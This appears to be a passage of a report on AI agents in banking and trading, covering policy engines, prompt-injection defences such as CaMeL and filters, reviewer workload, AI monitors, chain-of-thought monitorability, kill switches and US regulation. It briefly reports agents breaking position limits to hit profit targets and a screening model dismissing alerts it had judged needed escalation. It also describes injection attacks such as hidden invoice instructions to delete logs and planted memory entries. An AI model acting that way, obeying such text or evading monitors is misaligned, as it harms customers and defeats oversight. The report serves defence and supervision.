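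Banks can also check alerts that their agents have dismissed. If reviewers re-examine a random sample of n dismissals and find no missed crime, they can be 95% confident that the agent misses crime in fewer than about 3/n of its dismissals. They would need to check about 3,000 dismissals, and find no missed crime, to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise the crime. At a bank that dismisses a million alerts a year, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 missed cases.

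## Which technical safeguards limit what an agent can do?

The most reliable safeguards are ordinary software checks between the model and its tools, because an attacker who manipulates the model still cannot change their rules. These checks can cap a payment or refuse an unknown payee, but they cannot detect a bad action that the rules allow. Filters that search for hostile text stop simple attacks but often fail against attackers who adapt. Designs that prevent outside text from determining the agent's actions are much harder to defeat, though agents usually complete fewer tasks with them.

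### Controls proposed by European banks and insurers

In June 2026, the EFR, the round table of European banks and insurers, proposed controls for agents and asked its members for feedback before promoting them more widely. The proposals came from workshops with security specialists, and the paper contains no test results. Besides human approval and monitoring, the controls cover tools, inputs, memory, suppliers and the pace of trading.

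Several controls stop an agent from misusing its tools. Each agent gets its own identity, like a staff login, with permission to do only what its job requires, a principle called least privilege. A refund agent, for example, could look up payments and issue refunds but not edit a customer's address. Separate identities also let the bank see which agent made a request and withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others. The EFR wants stricter rules for tools that change something than for tools that only read. It also wants to prevent agents from raising their own permissions or editing the policies and logs that apply to them.

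Before a tool acts, a policy engine checks the request. The engine is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved payees. The EFR warns against relying on the model's reasoning alone. Other checks prevent accidents. For example, if an agent sends a payment, gets no reply and sends it again, a unique reference number lets the payment system recognise the repeat and pay only once.

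To protect agents from prompt injection, the EFR recommends removing hidden text, scripts and passages that look like instructions from documents, emails and web pages before the model reads them. The agent should open this material in an isolated environment, where code in a file cannot run or reach the bank's internal network. A validator then reviews the agent's plan. In the example of an invoice with hidden instructions, the validator rejects any plan that involves deleting logs and sends the case to a person. The validator can be a set of rules or another model, but text that fools the agent's model may also fool a second model.

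In an agent's memory, the EFR separates observations from entries the agent may use to decide future cases. A fraud agent could freely note that a customer logged in from a new country, but it could add a rule for judging later customers only if the rule came from a trusted, signed source. Any rule the agent inferred would stay in quarantine until somebody validated it. Each entry would record its origin, and old entries would expire. These restrictions would stop an attacker from planting false bank details for a supplier through a conversation, as long as the bank doesn't count conversations as a trusted source. Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm, but it also deletes useful knowledge.

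An inventory of suppliers' components would list every model, connector and memory library that an agent uses, with version numbers and known flaws. When a flaw becomes public, the bank could look up which agents it affects. The EFR also suggests running outside companies' agents in a separate part of the network with few permissions, so that a compromised identity-checking agent could not reach an insurer's claims system. It suggests using models from several providers in case an update makes one of them worse. The bank would then have to test each model, because models differ widely in how well they resist attack.

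### Four requests to the refund agent

These controls would have blocked the large refund that an attacker manipulated the customer-service agent into sending to an outside account. The EFR proposes a policy engine that blocks any refund that changes the beneficiary's account number or exceeds a set amount. Suppose the bank sets the maximum at €200 and allows refunds only to the card or account that made the original payment. The table shows four requests, with invented amounts, that an attacker might persuade the model to send.

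| Request | Payee check | Amount check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to a new account | Fails | Fails | Blocked |
| €150 to a new account | Fails | Passes | Blocked |
| €4,800 to the card that paid | Passes | Fails | Blocked |
| €150 to the card that paid, based on a false claim | Passes | Passes | Paid |

The bank needs both checks because each one stops a payment that the other would allow. The last request gets past both. The customer paid a €150 fee and falsely claims that the bank had promised to waive it. The software allows the refund because it goes to the right card and is below the maximum. Only the model assesses whether the claim is true, and it accepts the claim.

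If 100 customers learn that the same story works, the bank loses €15,000. A daily cap of €5,000 on the agent's total refunds would limit the loss. But 33 false claims would nearly exhaust it, and honest customers would then have to wait until the next day.

The checks also depend on accurate data, so the software should read the original amount and card from the bank's own ledger rather than from the model, which could supply false ones if hijacked. The payee check would be much weaker if the same agent could also edit customers' account details, which is one reason for least privilege.

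### Why a check is stronger than an instruction

If the bank instead wrote "never refund more than €200" in the agent's instructions, a persuasive message from a customer could lead the agent to ignore the limit. The policy engine doesn't receive the message, only a few fields such as the amount and the account number, so it rejects a €4,800 refund whatever the customer wrote. The bank can also test the rule with amounts just above and below the limit, whereas no set of test conversations covers everything a customer might say.

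*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches by running an automated attacker against nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. The attacker learned from each reply, and every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in application code, which inspected each reply before delivery and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code does this job well when the secrets to look for are specified in advance. It can check a payee and an amount just as easily, but not whether a customer deserves a refund.

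A check outside the model also works when there is no attacker. In the portfolio experiment described earlier, most models exceeded a position limit once their profit target required it. A policy engine would have rejected those orders regardless of why the model placed them. An agent with a target that is hard to meet might still find a permitted way around a narrow rule, such as by splitting a €600 refund into three payments of €200. A limit on single payments therefore also needs a limit on the total.

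### What a check cannot judge

A policy engine can check whether a trade is permitted, but not whether it serves the client. The EFR describes a wealth-management agent that meets its return goal by buying volatile assets against the client's wishes. Fixed rules can catch many such trades by blocking asset types outside the client's mandate and holding unusually risky trades for review.

Other harmful trades break no rule. Suppose an agent manages €100,000 for a client who may own either of two similar share funds. Every week it moves €20,000 from one fund to the other, at a cost of 0.2% of the amount moved. Each trade is small, both funds are on the approved list, and the portfolio's risk hardly changes. After a year the client has paid €2,080 in trading costs with no benefit.

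The firm could cap how often the agent trades, but the cap might also block sensible trades in a turbulent month. It would not help a client who needs the money for a house in March and so should not own shares. If the firm recorded that date, software could block share purchases shortly before it. Somebody would have to ask the client for the date and keep the record current, and some of what matters to a client cannot be recorded in a database field.

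### Limits on orders and losses

Hard limits reduce the damage from bad decisions that pass the other checks. The EFR proposes slowing agents whose actions could move a market, capping their combined activity, and varying their timing so they don't all act at once. It mentions risk limits but does not set out a cap on losses, which a trading firm would also need.

Suppose a firm limits its agent to €50,000 per order, 20 orders an hour and €300,000 in any one share, and stops it for the day after a loss of €15,000. The per-order limit blocks a trade with an extra zero, and the hourly limit slows an agent that is stuck in a loop. Without the €300,000 limit, the agent could still put €1 million into one share within an hour. The loss limit stops a series of poor trades that are each acceptable on their own.

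A loss limit takes effect only after money has been lost, and it cannot guarantee a maximum loss. If the share opens 20% lower after overnight news, a full position has lost €60,000 before the firm can sell any. Even if every agent stays within its own limit, forty agents with the same settings could together hold €12 million of one share, so the firm also needs a limit on their combined position. In the simulated market described earlier, hard limits on each agent reduced the fall after a fake headline but did not prevent every crash.

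In Wang and Saxena's audit of academic trading designs, only systems that cannot trade can earn the top mark for tool security. A design that can place orders gets a lower mark even with strong protections, such as separate permissions for reading and trading or a second authorisation for each order. This grading is sensible because any protection can have a flaw, whereas an agent without a trading tool cannot place a bad order.

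### Checking the news

Trading agents also need protection from false reports. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents accept critical evidence only with a digital signature or a verified origin. Its example is an agent that responds to cyberattacks, but a trading firm could apply the same rule to news. The publisher would sign each article with a secret key, and the firm's software would use the matching public key to confirm, in a fraction of a second, who signed it and that nobody had changed it since. This would catch an impostor's press release or a headline altered in transit.

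A signature does not show that a report is true, and it would not have stopped the Associated Press hoax, which came from the agency's real account.

An agent has some protection against such cases if it waits for a second, independent source to confirm the report before acting on it. Websites that copy the same wire story count as one source, and so do agents that have read it.

Waiting for confirmation costs money when the report is true. Suppose an agent holds €1 million of a company's stock and reads that the company is under investigation. If the report is true, waiting ten minutes means selling at a price 2% lower, which costs €20,000. If it is false, selling at once and buying back after the correction costs 5%, or €50,000. On average, waiting is cheaper only if more than 29% of such reports are false (2 ÷ 7). The percentage is probably far lower for a good news agency, so a firm that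 considers only its own profit may prefer to sell immediately.

That calculation leaves out the harm to other investors when many agents sell on the same fake headline. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a second-source rule almost eliminated this harm. The delay also matters much less to a fund that plans to own the share for years and has little reason to sell on one report. A firm that needs speed could let its agent cancel purchases or sell a tenth of a position immediately, and require confirmation for any larger sale.

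### Filters against attackers who adapt

Filters are easy to add to an existing agent. Most are small models trained on examples of attacks. They read incoming text and block or remove whatever looks hostile.

Yang and colleagues tested three general safety models as filters in FinVault's simulated financial jobs. The best, LLaMA Guard 4, detected 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (44%) than of attacks (37%). GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 12% of legitimate requests but detected only 22% of attacks. If a bank received 10,000 requests a day and ten were attacks, LLaMA Guard 4 would catch about six of them and flag nearly 3,000 legitimate requests. The test included only 107 legitimate requests, so the false-alarm rates are rough.

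Those attacks were chosen in advance and did not adapt to the defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attackers who had plenty of computing power and adapted to each defence. Attack success rates for most of the twelve had originally been reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also exceeded 90% against three of the four filters tested, and reached 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Training the model to resist attacks did no better in one widely used test of agents, where adaptive attacks raised the success rate against a model called Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96%.

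More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. Together, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. A bank that tests its agent only with software could therefore miss weaknesses that people would find. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as part of a broader defence.

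Few attackers have those resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a more limited attacker, who learns only whether an attempt succeeded. The agents did banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks. When the PIGuard filter protected an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, no fixed attack succeeded, but 28% of adaptive attacks did, including 56% of those in the banking tasks. With the same filter and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, the overall rate was 8%. However, the filter also removed text that the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

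Attacks also succeeded much less often when the user's request was specific. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 17% when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document or web page asked, though only four tasks were of the second kind. Banks can apply this finding without buying anything. For example, employees can enter the payee and amount themselves instead of telling the agent to pay whatever is on the invoice, which gives an attacker less to influence.

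### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

Some designs assume that hostile text will reach a model and restrict what that text can change. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 design that divides the work between two models. Suppose an employee writes, "Pay the December invoice from our cleaning company." The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns those two values. Ordinary software runs the program without showing the values to the planning model. If the invoice contains an instruction to delete the audit logs, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that deletes them.

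The invoice could still contain a false account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these tags to allow or deny each tool call, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). The bank's policy might accept an amount from an invoice but take account numbers only from its own supplier records. This would prevent the agent from using a false account number on an invoice, but it would also block the first payment to any new supplier until somebody entered the supplier's details.

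Three other designs in Ma and colleagues' tests also restrict actions. Progent uses the user's request to write rules for which tool calls are allowed, and can update them during the task. DRIFT plans the expected steps and checks each action against the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value, such as the payee, comes from untrusted text. For each defence, the table shows how often agents completed ordinary tasks when not under attack and how often adaptive attacks succeeded.

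| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in outside text | 68.4% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 2.8% |
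| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

There were only 57 ordinary tasks, so a difference of a few percentage points in completion rates means little. Progent's results are close to those of its developers, who reported that 0.5–4.2% of adaptive attacks succeeded, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

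With GPT-5.4-mini, a simple reminder worked almost as well as CaMeL and did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. But its protection depended on the model, since 40% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. Similar prompt-based defences also failed against Nasr and colleagues' stronger attackers. CaMeL was more consistent in the banking tasks, where no attack succeeded against it with any of the five models tested.

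CaMeL can make an agent much less useful. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 15 of the 16 banking tasks without a defence, 13 with ROPE and only 6 with CaMeL. No banking attack succeeded against either defence. ROPE therefore looks like the better choice for payments, although four of the six researchers behind AutoDojo also developed it. In earlier research, agents using CaMeL completed no tasks on another benchmark with more open-ended tasks. No attack succeeded there either, but that result doesn't show that CaMeL can protect an agent while it does useful work.

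CaMeL makes agents less useful mainly because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If a search returns November's figures instead of December's, an ordinary agent can notice and search again. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that problem. Better planners should lose less usefulness, and some evidence supports this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no policies on where values came from, and such policies would probably have blocked more tasks.

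CaMeL's protection of a single agent does not necessarily extend to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues developed a version in which agents also keep instructions separate from outside data when they pass work to one another. In their tests of agent teams, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with the new version. The new version completed 3.2 percentage points fewer of the maintenance tasks, on average, than separate CaMeL agents did. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies gaps in how CaMeL tracks the influence of untrusted data, so CaMeL's formal guarantee is incomplete.

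False information also remains a problem, because outside data can affect which planned steps the program carries out. If the program pays only overdue invoices, a false date on an invoice can trigger a payment.

These designs also cannot handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the steps, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. Money-laundering investigations come close to this, because each transfer an agent finds determines where it should look next. A bank can still give an investigating agent read-only tools and leave any action on the account to a separate system with its own checks. A successful injection could then distort the agent's report, but the agent could not move any money.

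## Can people supervise agents and stop them in time?

People can check an agent's most important actions beforehand, but they cannot approve everything a busy agent does. For the rest, a firm has to notice problems early and stop the agent quickly. Surveys suggest that many firms are not well prepared for this.

### Checking before, during or after

Suppose an agent pays a bank's suppliers. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares each payment and an employee approves it before it is sent. With live supervision, the agent sends the payments itself while an employee watches for alerts and can stop the agent. With later review, an auditor checks a sample of last week's payments.

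Requiring an employee's approval can prevent a loss if the employee recognises the mistake, while live supervision can only limit the loss. If an agent sends 50 payments a minute, averaging €100, and the supervisor takes eight minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the agent will have sent €40,000. Later review usually comes too late to recover a payment, but it can reveal errors too small to notice one at a time. For example, an agent that overcharges each of 5,000 customers by €2 a day would take €900,000 in 90 days.

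Firms often use more than one of these arrangements. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 46% had agents that act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

### When approving everything stops working

A simple formula gives the number of people a firm needs to approve every action:

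reviewers = actions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60.

The table applies it to four agents, with invented figures.

| Agent's task | Actions per hour | Minutes per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling insurance claims | 4 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Issuing refunds | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Paying suppliers | 600 | 2 | 20 |
| Placing share orders | 3,600 | 0.5 | 30 |

One person can keep up with the claims agent. The refund agent needs three full-time reviewers. With one reviewer, it could issue only 20 refunds an hour, which may be no more than an employee could handle without the agent. For share orders, the delay matters as much as the cost, because the price may change during a 30-second review. Real firms would need more people than the formula gives, since reviewers take breaks and requests arrive in bursts.

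The table also counts each claim as one action, although an agent may take many steps to settle it. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB warned in its June draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If a claim took 200 steps and a reviewer spent 15 seconds on each, the review would take 50 minutes.

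### Which actions should wait for a person?

Breeden told central bankers that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that agents may need more sophisticated governance. The Bank of England is exploring this in its AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and universities that it runs with the FCA.

The FSB draft recommends human approval for selected actions. A firm could require one or two people to authorise any transaction above a set value, or keep agents out of the payment system so that a person has to execute each payment. It could also require approval when an agent attempts something outside its original task. If 5% of the refund agent's 60 hourly refunds were above the threshold, one person would spend nine minutes an hour checking three refunds.

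Breeden objects only to having people approve every action, so she and the FSB disagree less than it might seem. The harder problem is choosing which actions need approval. Value is a poor guide on its own, because changing a supplier's bank details moves no money but determines where every later payment to that supplier goes. Attackers can also keep each request below a value threshold.

The timing of checkpoints matters too. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey report on US banking, recommends checkpoints during a long task as well as at the end. For example, an employee could review an agent's decision that a struggling borrower does not qualify for a settlement. If the employee saw only the final letter demanding payment, it might look correct even if that decision was wrong.

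A bank can also approve an agent's rules instead of its individual actions. The fraud detection agent described at the start of this report works alongside a system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Nobody could review all of those signals, but the bank's analysts can review each new detection rule. A bad rule can affect thousands of customers, so it deserves a much longer review than a single payment, including a test on past transactions.

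### Reviewers who approve too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Reviewing a payment is a different task, but the experiment shows that expertise does not remove the problem.

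When Wolters Kluwer asked bankers which human factor most threatened their institution's AI safety, 34% chose automation bias, the most common answer. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often reviewers approve bad decisions.

Reviewing payments encourages careless approval because fraud is rare. If one in 1,000 supplier payments is fraudulent and a reviewer checks 240 a day, the reviewer will see a fraudulent payment about once every four days. Approving everything unread would save hours and rarely cause a visible problem.

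The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. But a perfect reviewer in this example would approve 99.9% of payments and a careless one 100%, so the bank would need a long time to tell them apart by their approval rates. It would learn more by adding fake bad payments to the queue, with software that blocks them from being sent, and counting how many each reviewer rejects.

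Reviewers also need evidence from sources other than the agent. A hijacked agent may describe a fraudulent payment persuasively, so the screen should show the supplier's details from the bank's own records. The targets managers set also affect oversight. Wolters Kluwer warns that rewarding staff for speed encourages automation bias, and the FSB recommends rewarding them for the quality of their oversight decisions.

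### AI that monitors AI

An AI monitor is a model that reads another agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and can block an action or send it to a person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical practice to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another.

A monitor could greatly reduce the work of supervising the supplier-payment agent. Reviewing all 600 hourly payments would take 20 people working full time. If the monitor flagged 1% of them, one person could review those six payments in 12 minutes. The monitor is only worth using if it flags most of the bad payments.

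In its draft, the FSB expects firms to need machines to help monitor agents as they deploy more of them. People would still set the agents' limits and respond to alerts, and the firm would remain accountable even if machines did most of the monitoring. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with a similar method, which IOSCO, their international body, calls "AI as a judge".

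Text that fools an agent may also fool its monitor, as with the validators described earlier. A bank can reduce this risk by giving the monitor information from the bank's own records. The bank should also test the monitor with simulated bad payments, because staff may come to trust a monitor that raises no alerts as readily as they trusted the agent.

### What logs and written reasoning show

A log records what an agent did, including which files it opened, which tools it called and what happened next. The log stays reliable even when an attacker controls the model, if ordinary software writes it and the agent cannot edit it. In the earlier example of a payments agent with false bank details in its memory, the log could show when the agent saved the details and which conversation they came from.

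Logs can also give early warning. The FSB suggests watching for agents that read more customer records or databases than their task requires. A refund agent that normally opens one account per request and suddenly opens 500 deserves attention even if it has not yet moved any money.

But a log may not show why an agent acted. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the news-reading agent sells its airline shares, its chain of thought might show that it relied on one unconfirmed report. The supervisor could then check the report and warn colleagues whose agents had read it.

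In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring a model's written reasoning as a unique opportunity for oversight, because a supervisor may see an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They also warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models. Earlier examples in this report support their caution. One sanctions-screening model dismissed alerts that it had itself assessed as needing escalation, and several pricing agents wrote about retaliation but never retaliated. A bank that buys its model may also receive only a summary of the reasoning.

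An alarming passage in an agent's written reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the agent is behaving well.

### Advanced models are becoming harder to monitor

On 2 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body that tests advanced models before release, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they expected.

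OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. It finds that several common ways of building more capable models can increase one or the other. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

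Neither organisation measured agents in banks. Still, a bank that upgrades to a more capable model may find its agent harder to supervise, so it should repeat its monitoring tests after each upgrade. It should also avoid relying on the agent's written reasoning for its most important controls.

### Do banks have kill switches?

A kill switch lets a firm stop an agent, or all its orders, at once. The most widely repeated figure on how many banks have one is wrong. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* turned a figure from Wolters Kluwer's April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals into a claim about missing controls.

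The survey asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Respondents chose one of four answers: 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures, 34% kill-switch protocols, 16% compensating customers and 12% preparation for adversarial attacks. The 72% figure is the sum of the first two.

Respondents chose their bank's weakest area from four options, so the results don't show how many banks lacked a kill switch. A respondent could choose the kill switch even if it was excellent, because the other three areas were stronger, or choose another area even if the bank had no kill switch. The survey also counted people rather than banks and covered AI in general, not only agents. The results do show where bankers feel weakest. If they had answered at random, the two leading answers would have received about 50% together.

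The confusion may have started with Wolters Kluwer's own press release, which said that 34% of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Wang and Saxena repeat the claim that 72% of banks lack one control or the other, but Corporate Compliance Insights correctly reports that these were the areas where respondents felt least prepared.

The UK survey gives firmer evidence of a gap between policy and practice. Of the firms that answered the full questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, as DIGIT notes. Without monitoring, a firm may not notice a problem in time to use a kill switch.

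### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A faulty program can cause large losses if nobody stops it quickly. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, accidentally reactivated a dormant program during a software update. The program lacked the necessary limits on its trading and sent millions of mistaken orders. Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes, according to American Banker.

The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes how the response failed. A technician had not copied the new software to one of eight servers. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

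Knight's staff did not recognise a warning as urgent, and they tried to repair the system before they stopped it. A control that blocked all the firm's orders would have worked even if nobody knew which server was at fault. Knight's program was not an AI agent, but staff supervising one could make the same mistakes. An agent's fault could be even harder to find quickly, because the cause might be a sentence in a document it read an hour earlier.

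### What a kill switch stops, and who may use it

A firm can stop an agent at several levels. It can remove one tool, such as the ability to send payments, and let the agent continue its research. It can also cut off one agent, every agent that uses the same model, or all the firm's automated orders. A narrow stop causes less disruption, but it works only if staff know where the problem is. If they don't, they should start with a wide stop and restore services as they rule out causes.

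Like a payment limit, the switch should work outside the model, by withdrawing the agent's access to its tools. It also has to stop any other agents or scheduled tasks the agent has started. If a supplier runs the agent, the bank may need the supplier to provide a switch, but the bank can still block the agent's access to the bank's own systems.

As Corporate Compliance Insights argues, a firm must give somebody the authority in advance to use the switch. At Knight's average rate of loss, waiting five minutes for a senior manager to answer the phone would have cost nearly $50 million. It therefore makes sense to let any trader or operations employee on duty stop a trading agent, without fear of punishment for an honest false alarm. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so the firm can reserve that decision for a few people who were not responsible for the fault.

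Staff also need to know when to act. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that most institutions have not defined abnormal behaviour, so they would switch an agent off too late. A firm could, for example, tell staff to stop a payments agent if it pays more than ten new suppliers in an hour. In Meghji's example, an agent can take a thousand bad actions in 20 seconds, and only an automatic limit could stop it in time.

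### What happens to open orders

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already started. Suppose an agent is selling 100,000 shares when a trader stops it. It has sold 40,000, has open orders at the exchange for another 25,000, and has not yet sent orders for the remaining 35,000.

The switch prevents the last 35,000 shares from going out, but it can't undo the sale of the first 40,000. It should also cancel the open orders, because otherwise they could trade later at a price that no longer makes sense. Some may trade before the cancellation arrives, so the firm has to confirm with the exchange how many shares it sold.

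Even if every cancellation succeeds, the firm still owns at least 60,000 shares, and their price may keep falling. If the agent was also trading options to offset that risk, stopping it halfway could leave the firm more exposed than before. A person therefore has to decide what to do with the remaining position. Selling everything automatically would be dangerous, as the simulated stop-loss crashes showed. Knight's staff faced this problem on a much larger scale, because the faulty program had left the firm with billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

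The bank can hold any payment the agent has prepared but not sent. For payments already sent, it has to find out which ones arrived and ask the receiving banks to return the mistaken ones. Those banks may be unable to do so if the recipient has spent the money.

### When stopping the agent interrupts payments

Using a kill switch can itself cause an incident. Meghji points out that if a bank suddenly removes an agent that handles payments or fraud checks, and nothing can take over its work, customers suffer. Wages may arrive late, and a company may miss a deadline to pay its supplier. If the agent checks payments for fraud, the bank has to choose between holding all of them and sending them unchecked.

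Manual work can replace only a small part of a fast agent's output. Suppose a bank stops a fraud-checking agent that normally handles 3,000 payments an hour, and finds 20 employees who each need three minutes per payment. They can check 400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 2,600 an hour. The bank could have them check the largest payments and use an older, rule-based system for the rest. Banks' continuity plans include manual reviews, fallback queues and ways to reroute work, but another American Banker article questions whether these plans would work in practice.

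Given this objection, a bank should prepare a fallback, but it still needs a switch. Meghji recommends gradual steps. A bank could first slow the agent down, then restrict what it may do, then require a person to approve its actions, and shut it down only if those measures fail. The FSB draft also includes a gradual transfer of work from the agent to people. But if a trading agent is losing millions a minute, the bank should shut it down immediately, since no customer is waiting for the agent's next order.

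Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch a bank has not tested in production "isn't a control". A bank could stop one agent for ten minutes at a quiet time and check that the agent's orders disappear, the fallback starts and the right people receive a message. It should also rehearse the restart.

### Restarting safely

Before restarting an agent, staff should save its logs and memory, because a restart could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. They then need to find the cause. If an attacker planted a false entry in the agent's memory, restarting it with the same memory would bring the problem back.

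They also have to compare the agent's list of unfinished work with the bank's own records. Otherwise the agent might repeat a payment that an employee made by hand during the stoppage, or skip one that nobody made. The agent can then return with low limits and a person approving each action, which is practical again at that reduced speed. The bank can relax these controls as the agent completes more work without errors.

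## What do regulators ask, and who is liable when an agent errs?

Lawmakers wrote most of the binding rules that now apply to AI agents in finance before such agents existed. These rules hold a firm responsible for its orders, payments and advice, whatever software produced them. Newer documents discuss agents directly, but most are non-binding guidance. A bank will usually have to repay a customer if the bank's agent makes a mistaken payment, but it is much less clear who pays when the customer's own agent makes the mistake.

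When something goes wrong, a regulator can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule. Guidance only describes what supervisors consider good practice, so a firm may depart from it. But a firm with poor controls may also be breaking a binding rule.

### Trading rules in the United States

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds a preset credit or capital threshold, looks like a pricing or size error, or appears to be a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep them under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

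The rule makes no exception for agents. Prompting an agent to keep orders small would probably not satisfy the rule, so a broker needs hard limits outside the model.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's faulty program ran. It did not prevent the loss, but it allowed the SEC to fine Knight $12 million. The rule covers brokers, so an asset manager that runs an agent depends on its broker's controls. It also does not require anyone to check whether a trade serves the client. If a thousand agents each made a small sale, every sale could pass the controls.

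FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires every member to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law, including written procedures and named supervisors. In 2024 it told members that its rules are technology-neutral and cover generative AI. Its oversight report for 2026 discusses agents that act without approval, exceed their authority or take steps that are hard to audit. The report creates no new duties, but it suggests that firms consider tracking agents' actions and restricting what they can do.

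One FINRA rule is hard to apply to LLM agents. It requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The supplier's engineers trained the model, but an employee of the broker may have written the prompt that determines the agent's strategy. The employee seems more likely to need registration, even if they don't think of writing a prompt as designing an algorithm.

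### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

Banks have long had separate guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. Under the 2011 version, SR 11-7, regulators expected banks to have each model checked by people who did not build it. The three federal banking agencies replaced that version on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) describes the new approach as risk-based in its notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

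The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A bank whose agent dismisses money-laundering alerts therefore cannot rely on either document, but the law still requires the bank to detect and report suspicious activity.

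The exclusion can produce odd results. If an agent consults a conventional credit-scoring model and then decides whether to offer a loan, the guidance appears to cover the score but not the agent's decision, which may be the riskier step.

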